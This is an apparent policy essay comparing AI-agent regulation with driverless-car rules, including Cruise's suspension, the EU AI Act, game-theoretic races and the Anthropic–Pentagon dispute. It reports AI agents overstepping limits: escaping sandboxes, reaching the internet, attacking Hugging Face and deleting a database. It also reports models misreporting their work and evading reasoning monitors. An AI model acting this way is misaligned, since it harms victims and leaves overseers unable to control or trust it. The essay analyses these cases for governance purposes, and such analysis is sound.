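Governments extended the permission in steps and required cars to have an additional safety capability at higher speeds. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a record of the amendments, shows that the speed limit rose from the original 60 km/h to 130 km/h in January 2023. But a car may use the system above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre. The likely reason is that stopping in a motorway lane is much more dangerous when the traffic behind is fast.

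In June 2026 the same UN forum adopted rules for cars that need no driver. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent person. Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety, show that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring and reporting its performance after sale, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on these methods than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This makes sense for a car that has to handle a whole city, because regulators can't write a formula for everything that happens at a busy junction the way they can for one vehicle cutting in on a motorway.

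The new rules leave out assisted driving, as CTV News reported, and critics see the law weakening there. In January, *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European road safety group ETSC, warned that separate UN standards would allow previously restricted features in cars whose driver is still officially in charge. It calls the technology "Level 2++" and considers it risky. A manufacturer can then sell a car that does most of the driving while the person remains responsible for watching it. Programmers who approve an agent's requests without reading them are in a similar position.

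### The suspension of Cruise

California requires companies to hold separate permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for testing automated vehicles with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. In 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, held all three and was running driverless taxis in San Francisco.

On the evening of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk and knocked her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) found that this movement increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it.

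Pulling over after a collision is normally safe because it gets the vehicle out of traffic. Here the car carried out this safety routine when the safe action was to stay still. A rule that requires a fail-safe doesn't ensure that the fail-safe suits every accident.

DMV officials met Cruise the next day and watched video that ended when the taxi first stopped. According to the order, Cruise did not tell them that the taxi had moved again, and they learned of the movement only from another government agency. Cruise disputed that it had withheld the video. The DMV received the full recording on 13 October and suspended two of the permits on 24 October.

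The grounds for the order were that Cruise's vehicles might be unable to respond safely to accidents involving pedestrians, and that the company's omission had made it harder for officials to assess the danger. Police could impound any vehicle that Cruise kept operating under the suspended testing permit, and asking for a hearing would not delay the suspension. Cruise soon stopped its driverless taxis nationwide.

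The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) adds that Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. California thus reduced what the cars could do alone without banning them or requiring any immediate change to their software. This is strong evidence for step 4, at least for cars. The DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet after an incident with a fire truck, according to InsideEVs.

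Several features of driving helped. Each vehicle was registered and belonged to a company with an office in the city. The accident happened on a public street and injured someone, so it could not stay secret for long. The cars recorded video, and they were large physical objects that the police could tow away.

Even with these advantages, the suspension took 22 days, half of them spent getting the full video. Having more than one regulator helped, because another agency supplied the missing fact, but it could also cause confusion. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) explains that the DMV shares authority over these cars with the state's Public Utilities Commission, which had authorised their expansion despite the city's safety objections.

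### Whether regulation can end a race

Cruise is also part of Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to the claim that competition defeats restraint. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they define an arms race as competitors deploying more and more powerful AI without adequate oversight, so that riskier companies beat safer ones. They leave out military AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

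1. Companies cut safety when other people bear the cost of accidents and customers can't judge how safe a product is.
2. This happened in many industries, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation.
3. Inspections, liability and labelling made companies bear the costs themselves, and the races ended.
4. Races over AI will also arise in particular sectors, so each sector's regulator should deal with its own.

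Narayanan and Kapoor use driverless cars as a test case. Waymo has been cautious and has the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively, did worse, and shut down. Uber sold its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, which critics accuse of using customers as testers, faces lawsuits and investigations. They conclude that safety helped companies succeed, and that the threat of losing a licence played a small but useful part.

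Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from only four companies, and Tesla's result was still open when they wrote. Waymo also belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which could afford to wait. When General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, it cited the cost of expansion and growing competition. Narayanan and Kapoor write that Cruise's licence was "revoked", but the DMV suspended it and told the company how to apply for its return. Still, the suspension took Cruise off the road while Waymo kept operating, so it is reasonable to think that it contributed to Cruise's failure. The self-driving industry shows at least that a company can lose to its competitors by being careless.

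Narayanan and Kapoor contrast automated driving with social media, where TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms and regulators were slow to act. They give two reasons for the difference. It is fairly easy to trace a crash to a faulty vehicle but very hard to trace a social harm to an algorithm, and societies have had more than a century to develop standards for transport. In the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

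AI agents fall between these cases. When Replit's agent deleted a customer's database, the customer knew which company to blame. When agents broke into Hugging Face, the company didn't know whose they were until OpenAI contacted it. Scott Shambaugh still doesn't know who ran the agent that attacked him. Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy should work well for accidents like Replit's, but less well when the victim can't identify the company.

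Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about competition between countries also fits agents badly. They see no straightforward reason for countries to compete by relaxing safety, because accidents mostly harm the country that allowed them. Their example is nuclear power, which local fear of accidents held back in many places. Accidents with a hospital's diagnostic software or a city's taxis do mostly cause local harm, but an agent with internet access can do damage in any country. If a government regulates agents loosely, much of the harm may therefore fall on other countries. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude cyberattacks from this discussion because they class them as misuse, but the attack on Hugging Face was not deliberate misuse by anyone at OpenAI.

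### What the EU, California and Singapore require

The first definition in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, describes an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act's preamble explains autonomy as some independence from human involvement, which mixes a system's ability to act alone with its permission to do so. The definition only helps determine which systems the Act covers. Unlike the 60 km/h limit, it sets no maximum level of autonomy.

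Article 14, on human oversight, sets the limits. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mostly on what a system is used for and includes recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must match the system's risk and level of autonomy. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority.

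Article 14 therefore regulates permission, but mostly leaves companies to decide where a person steps in. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes how they might do so. A *checkpoint* always stops the agent at a fixed step, while an *escalation* happens only when the agent judges that it needs help. Checkpoints are easier to audit because the design shows where they are. Companies can also limit the effects of the agent's actions. With *write staging*, an agent in a benefits office might save its decision as a draft, which an official can correct before it becomes final.

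Safin and Balta argue that an agent's autonomy has to be set together with its reach, meaning what it can affect. An agent that reads new laws and posts summaries can run unsupervised because it cannot change any official record. An agent that makes payments needs a person at each important step. This is a sensible way to apply a vague duty, although their chart of viable combinations is a sketch that isn't based on measurements.

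An ordinary coding agent is not high-risk under the Act, and the agent that attacked Shambaugh probably was not either. If a company used a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, the system would become high-risk, and the company could take on the supplier's duties because it had changed the system's purpose. These duties depend on how the system is used, as Narayanan and Kapoor would want.

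Few companies have had to comply yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply to most listed uses in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. At the rate METR estimated, time horizons would grow about 13-fold between August 2026 and December 2027.

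Separate EU rules, which have applied since August 2025, address both the abilities and the tendencies of AI models. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Code of Practice, which covers tendencies as well as abilities, sets out one way to comply. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, so it is unclear whether these rules would cover a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not released.

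California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, is much more direct. When someone sues over harm allegedly caused by AI, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue in defence that it caused the harm autonomously. This comes close to writing the sceptic's step 3 into law, because in these lawsuits some person or company is always treated as being behind the AI.

Under AB 316, a company can still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was at fault. Suppose an agent deletes a client's files after its developer tested it thoroughly and its user ignored three warnings. The developer can't blame the agent, but it can blame the user. AB 316 sets no limit on autonomy, but it gives everyone who supplies it a reason to consider how much is too much, provided that victims can identify the suppliers.

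Singapore has written the most specific advice on agents. Its regulator IMDA published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to choose suitable tasks and limit an agent's tools and access before using it, define when a person must approve an action, test and monitor the agent, and train its users. Most of this advice concerns what an agent is permitted to do. The framework is voluntary, like the White House accord that American companies signed in September.

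| Rule | What it regulates | Whom it binds | How anyone would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN lane-keeping regulation | Permission, on condition of a minimum ability | Car manufacturers | Approval tests, the data recorder, crashes |
| California's permits for automated vehicles | Permission | The company that tests or runs the cars | Crashes, video, reports from other agencies |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Permission in high-risk uses | Suppliers, with related duties for users | Activity logs, incident reports, inspections |
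| EU duties for the most capable models | Ability and tendency | Model developers | The developers' own tests and incident reports |
| California's AB 316 | Who can be liable for harm | Developers, modifiers and users | A victim sues |
| Singapore's framework | Mostly permission | Nobody | The organisation's own checks |

### Where the comparison with driving fails

An automated car only drives, so lawmakers can compare it to a competent and careful human driver. A general-purpose agent may write software and negotiate refunds, and no single human standard covers both. Regulators can set standards for particular jobs, as the EU does for recruitment, but an agent's owner can give it a new job by typing a sentence.

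Greater ability also affects risk differently in cars and agents. A more skilful automated car is nearly always safer, so the UN could base permission on ability. A more skilful agent makes fewer careless mistakes, but it can also do more damage if it exceeds its limits. OpenAI's agents found flaws that the software's makers hadn't known about. They would have passed a test that measured only whether they matched a competent human hacker.

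Registration is partly a matter of effort. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers to enter most listed high-risk systems in a database, and the UN regulation requires an approval mark on every car of an approved type. But the EU database records products, not individual agents, and an agent that contacts a stranger's server usually carries nothing like a car's number plate to identify its owner. Autonomy certificates like those Feng and colleagues propose would help honest companies recognise each other's agents, but would do little about an agent whose owner wants to stay anonymous or has downloaded published weights.

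Without identification, penalties lose much of their force. For a company that cares only about money, breaking a rule pays when

gain > probability of being caught × penalty

Breaching Article 14 can cost a company €15 million, or 3% of its worldwide turnover if that is more. If ignoring the rule saved €2 million and the fine were €15 million, the company would still expect to profit unless the chance of being caught exceeded about 13%. A crash on a San Francisco street is almost certain to come to light, but an overseer at a recruitment firm who confirms every rejection without reading it may never be noticed, because rejected applicants don't see how the firm decided.

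The logs that the Act requires could help by showing, for example, that one person confirmed 400 rejections in an hour, an average of nine seconds each. Driving law goes further by requiring the car to check that the driver is available. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the danger of relying too much on the machine, but it does not require anyone to measure their attention. Planted requests, like those in Anthropic's experiment, would come closer to the UN's 30-second test.

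Borders matter less for cars than for agents because a car is in only one country at a time. Governments that joined the UN agreement recognise one another's approvals, and each still controls its own roads. An agent's owner might live in Brazil, rent a server in Finland and use a model from an American company to damage a shop in Japan. The EU's AI Act covers foreign suppliers if people in the EU use their system's output. Regulators can realistically collect a fine from a large foreign company, but not from an anonymous individual.

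The comparison with automated driving works best for the companies that develop the most capable closed models, because they are few and easy to identify. Yet their tests are regulated less strictly than California regulates tests of driverless cars. Cruise needed a permit to test without a safety driver even before it carried passengers, and it could not resume until the DMV was satisfied. OpenAI needed no such permit for the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and it decided when to restart them. Requiring a permit for tests of that kind would affect perhaps a dozen companies, and lawmakers would not have to define autonomy for every program that has some degree of it.

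## Companies that withheld autonomy in 2026

Although no law required it to, OpenAI twice halted some of its training in the months after the attack on Hugging Face, and shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its instructions. In the same year, Anthropic lost business with the American military because it refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons. Both companies gave up benefits that autonomy would have brought them, so their decisions test the claim that pressure defeats restraint, which is step C of the argument that autonomy will come regardless.

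### A game with two developers

Suppose two companies, A and B, sell similar agents, and each decides whether to let its agents act without approval. The table shows each company's profit in arbitrary units, with A's first.

| | B withholds autonomy | B grants autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds autonomy | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A grants autonomy | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B withholds autonomy, A earns 4 by granting it and 3 by withholding it. If B grants it, A earns 2 by granting and 1 by withholding. A therefore earns one unit more by granting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both grant and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 if both had withheld. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the simplest version of step C.

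The result changes if granting autonomy is costly enough to the company that does it. Because granting gains one unit, withholding becomes the best choice when

(chance of a penalty × its size) + (chance of an accident × the company's own loss) > 1

For example, a 10% chance of a 6-unit fine costs a company 0.6 units on average, and a 5% chance of an accident that costs it 10 units adds 0.5. The total of 1.1 is enough to make both companies withhold autonomy, and each earns 3 units. Neither cost is enough alone. With only the fine, both companies would still grant autonomy, so the fine would reduce their average earnings to 1.4 units each without making anyone safer.

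The accident term includes only the company's own losses. If its agents do 100 units of damage to strangers, the inequality stays the same unless liability law makes the company pay for some of it. The game also leaves out managers who would withhold autonomy to protect other people even at a loss, and customers who pay extra for a careful supplier.

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped the most capable models on its research computers from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided project by project what could resume.

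On 7 August, OpenAI said that its unreleased model Astra might have reached a critical level of skill in cybersecurity. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official who said the company had voluntarily told the government about the delay. Axios thought OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks.

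On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller training runs and tests continued. The company used the time to isolate its research computers better and to monitor more of its models' work. Before the attack, it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. It now required such monitoring for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

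OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August but kept holding back some smaller experiments, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It then released Astra with two restrictions. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. A monitoring system checks Astra's reasoning and actions while it works for customers, and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. ChatGPT and Codex may then ask the user to review the action, while for API customers the task ends.

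The second halt followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to work offline during a training run got through a gap in the network controls and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. Detection was much faster than in July, when the alert that led OpenAI to act came about eight days after the break-in began. But if the September alert was of the most severe kind, staff took far longer to respond than the 30 minutes that OpenAI's new rule allowed.

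OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and halted their tool use. During the halt, it tested its defences by having teams of agents try to break out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed on 1 October. It also barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

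| What OpenAI held back | What prompted it | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The attack on Hugging Face and early signs of Astra's skill | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Its largest planned training run | The same | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | An agent in training reached the internet | 11 days | Attempts by agents to break out, as a test |
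| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of whether it kept to its instructions | Never released | Work on a successor |

These decisions refute the strongest form of step C, which holds that no company can stop on its own. OpenAI twice stopped valuable work, though no law or binding agreement with its rivals required it to. It said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. With a fixed supply of chips, 20 of every 120 units of computing power would go to monitoring, reducing the work the chips could otherwise do by about a sixth.

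But the two training halts lasted only about 25 days altogether, so they put OpenAI at little disadvantage. If they had delayed all of its progress by that long, and time horizons double every 131 days, a rival that never stopped would have gained about 14% on OpenAI in the length of tasks its agents could handle. The actual gain was probably smaller, because some training continued. For a six-month halt, the same calculation gives a factor of 2.6. OpenAI's behaviour in August and September is therefore weak evidence about what it would do if safety required a halt that long.

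The inequality helps explain why OpenAI paused when it did and why the pauses were short. An attack by its own agents made OpenAI expect larger losses from accidents, so stopping became worthwhile. It then used each pause to make accidents less likely, and after a few weeks continuing was worthwhile again. This is a sensible use of a pause, but the inequality also suggests that OpenAI would be less likely to stop for a danger nobody had noticed yet, or one that would mostly harm other people. OpenAI's managers may also have cared about the harm itself, but outsiders can't tell from the pauses how much that mattered.

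OpenAI's chief scientist, by contrast, spoke in August of "an incredible feeling of urgency to advance" and of preparing for similar developments outside the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company that expects its rivals to reach the same abilities soon will see less benefit in waiting.

OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to proceed. One of its tests used the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards customers get, tried to reach those targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far. Later that month, AISI reported that Astra completed unauthorised attacks more often than Sol in its own simulation. The two tests measured different situations, so neither refutes the other. But a company that relied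 only on its own test would have been too confident, and OpenAI had a product waiting to go on sale.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest match to the choice in the game, because the company judged that one model was too independent to sell. It had planned to release the model in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, describes a model that sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission and used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at explaining what it had done, but it had become better at finishing difficult jobs instead of stopping early, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness".

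*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. For example, an agent that receives the message "access denied" may have run into a fault, such as an expired password that the user would happily replace, or a limit that somebody set on purpose. Training that rewards only finished jobs encourages the agent to look for a way round in both cases, while training that punishes every attempt to get round an obstacle produces an agent that gives up when a harmless file is missing. The developer wants a model that can tell a fault from a limit, but the message often doesn't contain enough information to do so.

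This fits Soares's concern that training for long tasks rewards getting past obstacles of any kind. But it is only one model, and OpenAI had still to investigate what caused the change when it shelved the model. The case also illustrates the dispute between the sceptics and their opponents. OpenAI could have limited what the model was allowed to do by releasing it in a scaffold that required approval more often. It chose to work on the weights instead, presumably because customers want an agent that asks for approval at the right times.

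The accident term was probably the larger one here. An agent that ignores its user's limits and misreports its work harms the customer who pays for it, and the customer knows which company to blame. Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that companies will control AI because uncontrolled AI makes too many errors. Their claim fits this case well, but it fits less well with the July tests, in which the victim was not a customer and the monitors were off.

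OpenAI also gave up less by shelving the model than it might seem. It already had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company claimed to beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. The launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

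It is hard to judge whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model. Both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, which is close to one of the faults that had led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. Because this comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it doesn't show how much OpenAI had improved on GPT-6.1.

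The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had relied heavily on such monitors when it restarted training in August. Thezvi expects them to lose most of their value in the cases that matter most, although for now they could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. If so, a later pause would have to last longer, because better monitoring would no longer be enough to end it.

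OpenAI accepted some commercial cost to restrict its models. *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (Infobae, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice on a target in 53.5% of attempts in one test of recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The company therefore tightened the default restrictions, and acknowledged that this made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. Before using Astra more widely inside the company, it also built a central system called Control Room that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. OpenAI kept selling more capable agents while removing some of their permissions, as the sceptics say designers can.

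### Why one company finds it hard to promise to stop

Anthropic had once made a stronger commitment than any of OpenAI's pauses. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safeguards for increasingly capable models, required it to pause training if the models' abilities outgrew its capacity to control them. Axios reports that Anthropic withdrew this commitment in February 2026, and quotes a sentence about what would happen "If one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures". In the game, the developer that pauses earns 1 while its rival earns 4.

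A less selfish version of the worry is that customers may switch to a less careful company, whose agents cause more accidents. Suppose 10,000 customers use agents, half from a careful company and half from a careless one. The careful company's agents cause one serious accident a year per 1,000 customers, and the careless company's cause five. That makes 30 accidents a year (5 + 25). If the careful company withdraws its agents and all its customers switch to the rival, there will be 50. Withdrawing reduces accidents only if fewer than one in five of its customers switch.

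This is a good argument for a company that really is more careful than its rivals, but every company can believe this about itself, and then all of them carry on. The example also covers only one year, and a pause may do good later if the company uses it to find a safeguard that others adopt.

A company can avoid being the only one to withhold autonomy by promising to stop only if its rivals stop too. Rai reports that in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, joined others in the industry in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures. If the two companies competed only once, such statements would change nothing, because each would still earn one unit more by granting autonomy. But they compete month after month, so each can respond to what the other did.

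Suppose both withhold for as long as the other does, and both grant forever once either has broken the arrangement. A company that breaks it earns 4 instead of 3 in that round, then 2 instead of 3 in every later round. If it values each round at *d* times the one before, it gains 1 now and loses

*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = *d* / (1 − *d*)

later. The loss is at least as large as the gain when *d* is 1/2 or more. Cooperation can therefore last without any law, provided that the companies care enough about the future and notice quickly when a rival breaks the arrangement. If it takes two rounds to notice, the cheat gains 1 + *d* before the other responds, and *d* has to be at least 0.71.

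Both conditions were doubtful in the autumn of 2026. In November, Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Managers in that position have strong reasons to care about the next few months. Training is also hard to observe from outside. OpenAI resumed its most advanced training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, so a rival that had agreed to stop at the same time would have had no public notice for three weeks.

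Independent inspectors could shorten that delay. METR and Redwood Research ran a pilot review inside OpenAI earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times, they found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The review shows that outsiders can find things a company would not otherwise publish. A pact between rivals would need inspectors who have continuous access and are free to report that training has restarted.

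Governments could also penalize companies that don't cooperate, so that cooperation depends less on trust. The White House accord that American companies signed in September has no penalty because it is voluntary. Breaking a public promise may still damage a company's reputation, but Anthropic's change to its scaling policy shows that a company can withdraw a promise it has come to regard as a mistake.

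### A customer that objected to the limits

The US government penalised Anthropic for withholding autonomy in its dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. This is the opposite of the two-developer game, where the penalty falls on a company that grants autonomy.

Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic considered both uses unsafe. The Pentagon insisted that it must be free to use any technology it acquired for any lawful purpose, and that a private supplier could not decide which operations to allow. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that on 27 February, after negotiations failed, President Trump ordered every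 federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries.

The label required all military contractors, suppliers and partners to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. The company stood to lose a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and possibly a good deal of business with firms that also sold to the military. In the game, such a measure raises the cost of restraint. If the government takes *w* units from a company that withholds autonomy, the company does better by withholding only when

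expected penalty for granting + own expected loss from accidents > 1 + *w*

If *w* were 2, for instance, the costs of granting autonomy would have to exceed 3 units instead of 1. Anthropic nevertheless kept both limits and sued, which led to two rulings that appear to conflict.

Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against the company for publicly criticising its position. She also found that Anthropic had received no notice or chance to respond. She added that the department's assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of how the company's technology worked, which Anthropic could easily have cleared up.

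A federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September, in a separate case about another designation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that what mattered was what the company did, not why. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered necessary and authorised.

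The rulings differ mainly because they apply different laws. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the law in the San Francisco case defines a supply chain risk largely in terms of hostile or malicious conduct. The law in the Washington case covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology's operation. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the San Francisco case.

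Together, the rulings suggest that the government may not punish a company for arguing publicly for limits on autonomy, but that the Defense Department may refuse to use a product because of those limits. The department can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The Washington ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. The resulting penalty for restraint is smaller than the one the government announced in February, which required contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic. After the ruling, Anthropic said it was considering further review.

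The appeals court's reasoning also bears on whether a limit on autonomy should be in the contract or in the model. A customer who breaks a contractual limit still has a working model, but if the developer trains the limit into the model, the model may refuse. The court's majority noted that Anthropic, by its own account, "encodes restrictions into Claude". Such a restriction is harder for a customer to remove, so someone worried about misuse would want it there and a military commander might not. Both sides thus treated the model's behaviour as something Anthropic had chosen and could change, rather than treating autonomy as a fixed property of the technology.

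Anthropic's refusal is better evidence against step C than OpenAI's short pauses. The company faced a powerful customer, a public campaign against it and a measurable loss, and it had kept its limits for at least seven months by the time of the Washington ruling. It may have expected to lose even more if its model caused wrongful deaths, or believed that employees and other customers would value the refusal. It may also have thought the use was wrong, regardless of what it would lose by refusing. The inequality covers only the first of these motives.

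In August, during this dispute, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, so that its agents needed less approval from programmers. This is consistent with its ban on autonomous weapons, because a mistaken change to a program, unlike a mistaken attack on a person, can usually be reversed. Most of Anthropic's customers also gain from an agent that needs less approval, while the weapons ban mattered mainly to one customer and its contractors. A company will find it easier to withhold autonomy from one use than from its whole product.

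A company's refusal also restricts only its own models. The Pentagon can look for a supplier that accepts its terms, and if five suppliers each had an independent 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse is about one in three. Congress could remove the advantage of agreeing by setting the same limit for every supplier. Without such a law, Anthropic bears the consequences of refusing, and the military may still get the weapon.
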